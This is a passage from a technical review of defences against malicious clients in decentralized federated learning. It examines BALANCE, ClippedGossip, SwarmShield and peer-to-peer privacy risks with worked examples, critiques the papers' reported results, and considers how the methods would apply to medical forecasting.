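The first term is the initial error, which shrinks during training. The second comes from random sampling of the data. The third bounds the harm that accepted models can do. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ and $L$ bound the curvature of the loss, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients, and $\rho$ and $\psi$ bound the sizes of the gradient and the model.

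The theorem assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and would still form one connected network without the malicious ones. It sets no limit on the number of malicious neighbours. A second theorem covers neural networks, but it guarantees only that training gets close to a point where the loss is flat, where the model may still be poor.

This guarantee limits the harm from neighbours but doesn't show that they help, since its third term vanishes when $\alpha$ is 1, meaning that the client ignores everyone. The printed proof never uses the assumption that the network is connected. With the paper's settings for a simple regression task, the third term is also hundreds of times larger than the error of a model whose parameters are all zero.

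The experiments are better evidence. Fang and colleagues connected 20 clients so that each had ten neighbours, and made four of the clients malicious. Most of a client's images showed the same digit, so honest models differed considerably. The table gives the error of the worst-off honest client, which is a stricter measure than an average over clients:

| Rule | No attack | Random numbers as training inputs | Attack designed against the trimmed mean | Attack designed against BALANCE |
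|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Median | 14% | 45% | 63% | 66% |
| Krum | 10% | 90% | 15% | 14% |
| UBAR | 14% | 90% | 14% | 14% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Guessing gives an error of 90%, and clients that trained alone had errors of up to 29%, so BALANCE kept most of the benefit of training together. Its advantage was clearest in a ring, where each client has only two neighbours. The median of two values is their average, so using the median there gives no more protection than averaging. The median's worst error reached 90% under six of the seven attacks, while BALANCE's was at most 12%.

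BALANCE also did well when each client had images of only three digits. Its worst error was 10% without an attack and 14% with one, while the median's was 56% even without an attack. This is encouraging for hospitals with unusual patients, but the limit needs careful tuning. Clients reject honest neighbours if it tightens too quickly and accept malicious ones if it starts too loose.

### When most neighbours are malicious

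Rules that compare neighbours only with one another need most of every client's neighbours to be honest, not just most of the network. He et al. point out that earlier schemes based on the trimmed mean have this requirement and also need honest clients to be densely connected.

Consider ten clients, one of which, A, is a new patient's device with no useful data. A has three neighbours, B, X and Y, and the remaining six clients can reach A only through B. Two situations look the same to A:

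| Malicious clients | Correct value | B sends | X sends | Y sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any rule that A applies to these three values gives the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one. Following the majority works when B is malicious but fails when X and Y are, even though eight of the ten clients are then honest. B could pass on what the other six clients report, but A cannot tell whether B is making it up.

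If A had enough data to arrive at a value near 1 by itself, it could reject the zeros, which is how BALANCE can survive a malicious majority. Fang and colleagues report that it withstood their strongest attack when 16 of the 20 clients were malicious, which means that at least seven of each honest client's ten neighbours were malicious.

A client's own data protect it less well against an attacker who stays just inside the limit. Suppose that every model a client accepts comes from malicious neighbours, who always send a slope 11% below the client's current one. Averaging lowers the client's slope by about 5.5% per round, and training then closes part of the gap to the correct slope of 1. Even at BALANCE's strictest limit, the slope after averaging eventually settles at these values:

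| Share of the gap that training closes per round | Slope | Forecast for a patient at 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 0.90 | 161 |
| A tenth | 0.63 | 114 |
| A hundredth | 0.15 | 26 |

The client's reference moves with the attack, as it does when voters compare each new model only with the last accepted one. The theorem's third term has the same pattern, since it grows as the learning rate falls. Fang and colleagues' attack on BALANCE also made small changes to honest models, yet it raised the worst error by only one percentage point in the main test. Real training may correct the models more strongly than the lower rows assume, or a more damaging attack may be possible.

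### Links between honest clients

The guarantee for ClippedGossip depends on how well the honest clients are connected as well as on who their neighbours are. With a suitable clipping distance, a round of exchange is certain to bring the honest models closer together if

$$p > c\sqrt{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest total weight that any honest client gives to malicious neighbours. The number $p$ measures how quickly the honest clients would agree by themselves. It is 0 if they are disconnected and at most 1. The theorem does not give a value for the constant $c$, but the condition still allows a comparison between networks. For ten clients, one of them malicious, that weight all models equally:

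| Network | $p$ | $\delta$ | The guarantee holds if $c$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

A ring limits the spread of damage when clients don't screen their neighbours, but it has much the weaker guarantee when they do. The attacker has a third of the weight at each of its two neighbours. Without the attacker, the honest clients form a line, so information travels slowly between them.

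He and colleagues also prove that a single malicious client can defeat every possible rule if it sits between two groups. Suppose all hospitals in region A have the value 0. The region has one link to region B and one to a malicious client, which pretends to speak for another region the same size as B. In one case, region B has 0 and the malicious client reports 1. In the other, region B has 1 and the malicious client reports 0. Region A receives one 0 and one 1 in both cases, but the true average over the honest hospitals is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so even the best compromise, 0.25, is wrong in both.

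The regions can be any size, and every honest hospital can have mostly honest neighbours. A federation that relies on a single link between two countries would have this weakness. A later paper, *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), raises a different objection, that ClippedGossip breaks the assumption that nobody knows which participants are honest.

### SwarmShield

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues introduced swarm learning for medical data in 2021. In this ledger-based scheme, the participants elect a leader each round to merge their models. The survey *Swarm Learning* (2024) warns that poisoning is harder to detect without a central authority to monitor the updates, and describes an attack in which the leader poisons the model.

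*SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) adds screening to swarm learning. Each participant publishes a digital fingerprint of selected layers of its model, and the group elects a leader, guided by trust scores from earlier rounds. The leader checks the fingerprints, compresses the parameters to a few dimensions and groups similar models together. It then updates each participant's trust score according to its model's distance from the centre of the main group. The merge excludes participants whose scores are far below average and weights the rest according to their scores.

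This is closer to screening by a server that changes each round than to neighbours judging one another. In the protocol as printed, the other participants adopt the leader's model without checking the merge. Voting based on trust makes a malicious leader less likely, but a malicious participant that first gained trust could become leader and publish any model.

The trust score can also penalise honest participants. In each round, a participant at distance $d$ from the centre scores $1 - d/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance. Three honest hospitals with values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 would score 0, 1 and 0, even though their values are close. Averaging over past rounds reduces this effect but does not remove it.

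The main experiments used three machines, one of them malicious. All the attacks were data poisoning: false labels, heavy random noise, and two methods (FGSM and PGD) that calculate small changes to the inputs to mislead a model. The three datasets contained everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), images of skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and heart recordings to classify as normal or abnormal (TwoLeadECG). Each cell gives the accuracy without SwarmShield and then with it:

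| Attack | Photographs | Skin lesions | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% / 57.8% | 74.1% / 74.7% | 99.3% / 98.8% |
| False labels | 57.8% / 71.6% | 72.9% / 73.8% | 40.8% / 2.0% |
| Heavy noise | 57.8% / 71.5% | 74.6% / 74.5% | 91.1% / 99.7% |
| FGSM | 57.9% / 71.4% | 73.7% / 74.3% | 86.8% / 98.2% |
| PGD | 57.9% / 71.8% | 73.6% / 74.4% | 93.2% / 50.0% |

The figures for photographs are averages of the paper's results for each type of object, and they differ from the paper's own averages by up to 1.5 percentage points.

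The abstract's main result is an average improvement of 24.8% on the photographs. But the attacks had lowered the undefended model's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover. With SwarmShield, the model was about 14 points more accurate under attack than without an attack. Removing a malicious participant cannot explain that gain, because the run without an attack had none. Something else, such as the amount of training, must have differed between the runs, and the paper does not explain it. The attacks on the skin images also did little harm, so those results reveal little about the defence.

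On the heart recordings, the most informative test, SwarmShield almost completely undid the damage from noise and FGSM, but it lowered accuracy from 93% to 50% under PGD and from 41% to 2% under false labels. With only two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%, and a model that is wrong 98% of the time has learned the false labels almost perfectly.

Plain merging was far more accurate than the screened scheme under both attacks. Justine and colleagues explain that the attacks evade the screening, because mislabelled data produce normal-looking updates and PGD's changes resemble natural variation between heartbeats. Evasion would explain why screening didn't help, but not why it made accuracy worse. A more likely explanation is that the trust scores favoured the malicious participant over the two honest ones.

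A separate test on photographs, in which three of the ten clients were malicious, gives a more believable estimate of the benefit. SwarmShield was 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging under noise, FGSM and PGD attacks, but this test used a different method of grouping and scoring from the one in the main description. In a further test that varied the share of malicious clients, accuracy under false labels fell from 81.6% with 30% of clients malicious to 2.4% with 50%.

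Justine and colleagues discuss Krum in their review of earlier work, but their comparisons did not include it or any other robust server rule, such as the median or the trimmed mean. Their comparison with the state of the art mostly covers methods for training one model on misleading inputs or wrong labels. The results therefore cannot show whether an elected leader with trust scores does better than a fixed server that takes the median.

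### The security case against peers

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argue in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that removing the server gives every participant some of the server's power to influence other participants' models and to see their updates.

When a server averages the models of 36 equally weighted clients, a malicious client has a weight of 1/36 in everyone's model. In a ring, it has a weight of one third in each neighbour's model and can send each neighbour a different model.

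Malicious peers gain more influence from seeing their neighbours' separate models, whereas clients in server-based learning see only the shared average. A malicious client linked to all of a victim's neighbours sees enough to cancel what they send, as in the sandtrap attack. For example, if the victim's own value is 1.0 and its one honest neighbour sends 1.1, the attacker can send −2.1 to make the victim's average 0. If the current models arrive too late, the attacker can use those from the previous round with similar results.

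Seeing separate models also helps an attacker extract private data. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed training images from a neighbour's updates about as well as a malicious server could. They describe a dilemma in choosing how many links each client should have. Few links make each model more revealing, because it mostly reflects the data of its owner and nearby clients, but many links let an attacker see more models and separate one client's contribution from the rest.

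Screening addresses much of the argument about influence. A client at 1.0 that used BALANCE would reject −2.1 immediately, and accepted neighbours could move its model by at most 15% in the first round and 5.5% in the last. Fang and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the honest models and let them send different models to different neighbours, and BALANCE still withstood the attacks. Pasquini and colleagues argue that robust rules only hinder such attacks, and that clients of a server could apply the same rules to the model they receive. They could, but they would be screening the finished average and could not pick out the harmful update.

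Pasquini and colleagues calculate that in a chain of five clients, the last client's update reaches the first with a weight of only 1/54. They present this as a privacy problem, but it also limits the harm a malicious client can do to distant ones. How peer-to-peer schemes compare with a server also depends on whether the server is honest. A malicious server can replace everybody's model at once. Peer-to-peer schemes avoid that danger, but each client has to worry about all its neighbours.

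Screening does not stop peers from seeing each other's models, and it can make the privacy problem worse. Robust rules give more weight to a client's own model, which leaves more information about its data in the updates it sends. Secure aggregation would hide the separate models, but clients using BALANCE need to see them, so they face the same conflict between privacy and screening as a server that takes the median.

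Secure aggregation is also easier to defeat among peers. An attacker with two accounts can connect one to hospitals A, B and C and the other to B and C only. Subtracting the second total from the first reveals A's update. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peers can match the privacy of server-based learning only if every peer is connected to every other, which requires much more communication.

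Newer results do not settle the dispute. The placement studies of 2025 and 2026 found that attackers in well-chosen positions do considerably more damage, which supports the concern about influence. *SecureDFL* (2026) combines several kinds of protection and reports cutting the success of attacks by up to 98.5% in its own tests. Its stated limits include attackers who cooperate to manipulate trust scores, attacks that adapt over several stages, and clients with extremely different data. At least the extreme differences in data could easily arise among hospitals.

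### No test on clinical forecasts

There are no published results for BALANCE or SwarmShield on clinical forecasting. SwarmShield was tested on heart recordings, which are medical time series, but the task was to classify them. BALANCE's closest test was a regression on artificial data, where the model predicted a continuous value, as a glucose model does. With BALANCE, the worst client's mean squared error was 0.36 under every attack, compared with up to 3.93 for the median and over 100 for plain averaging.

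Those regression errors seem too low. According to the paper, the data included random noise with a variance of 1, so even a perfect model should have a mean squared error of about 1. Either the noise was smaller than described or the team calculated the error differently. The ranking of the rules could still be right.

The weakest point of these rules is their reliance on the client's own model, which would also be a problem in glucose forecasting. Suppose a newly diagnosed patient's device joins a trained network with an untrained slope of 0.5, while the honest devices have reached 1. Even BALANCE's loosest limit would accept only slopes between 0.35 and 0.65, so the device would reject every honest neighbour. It would have to accept its first model without checking it. In GluADFL, that model is the unscreened average of all devices, and using the median instead would give the patient some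 protection.
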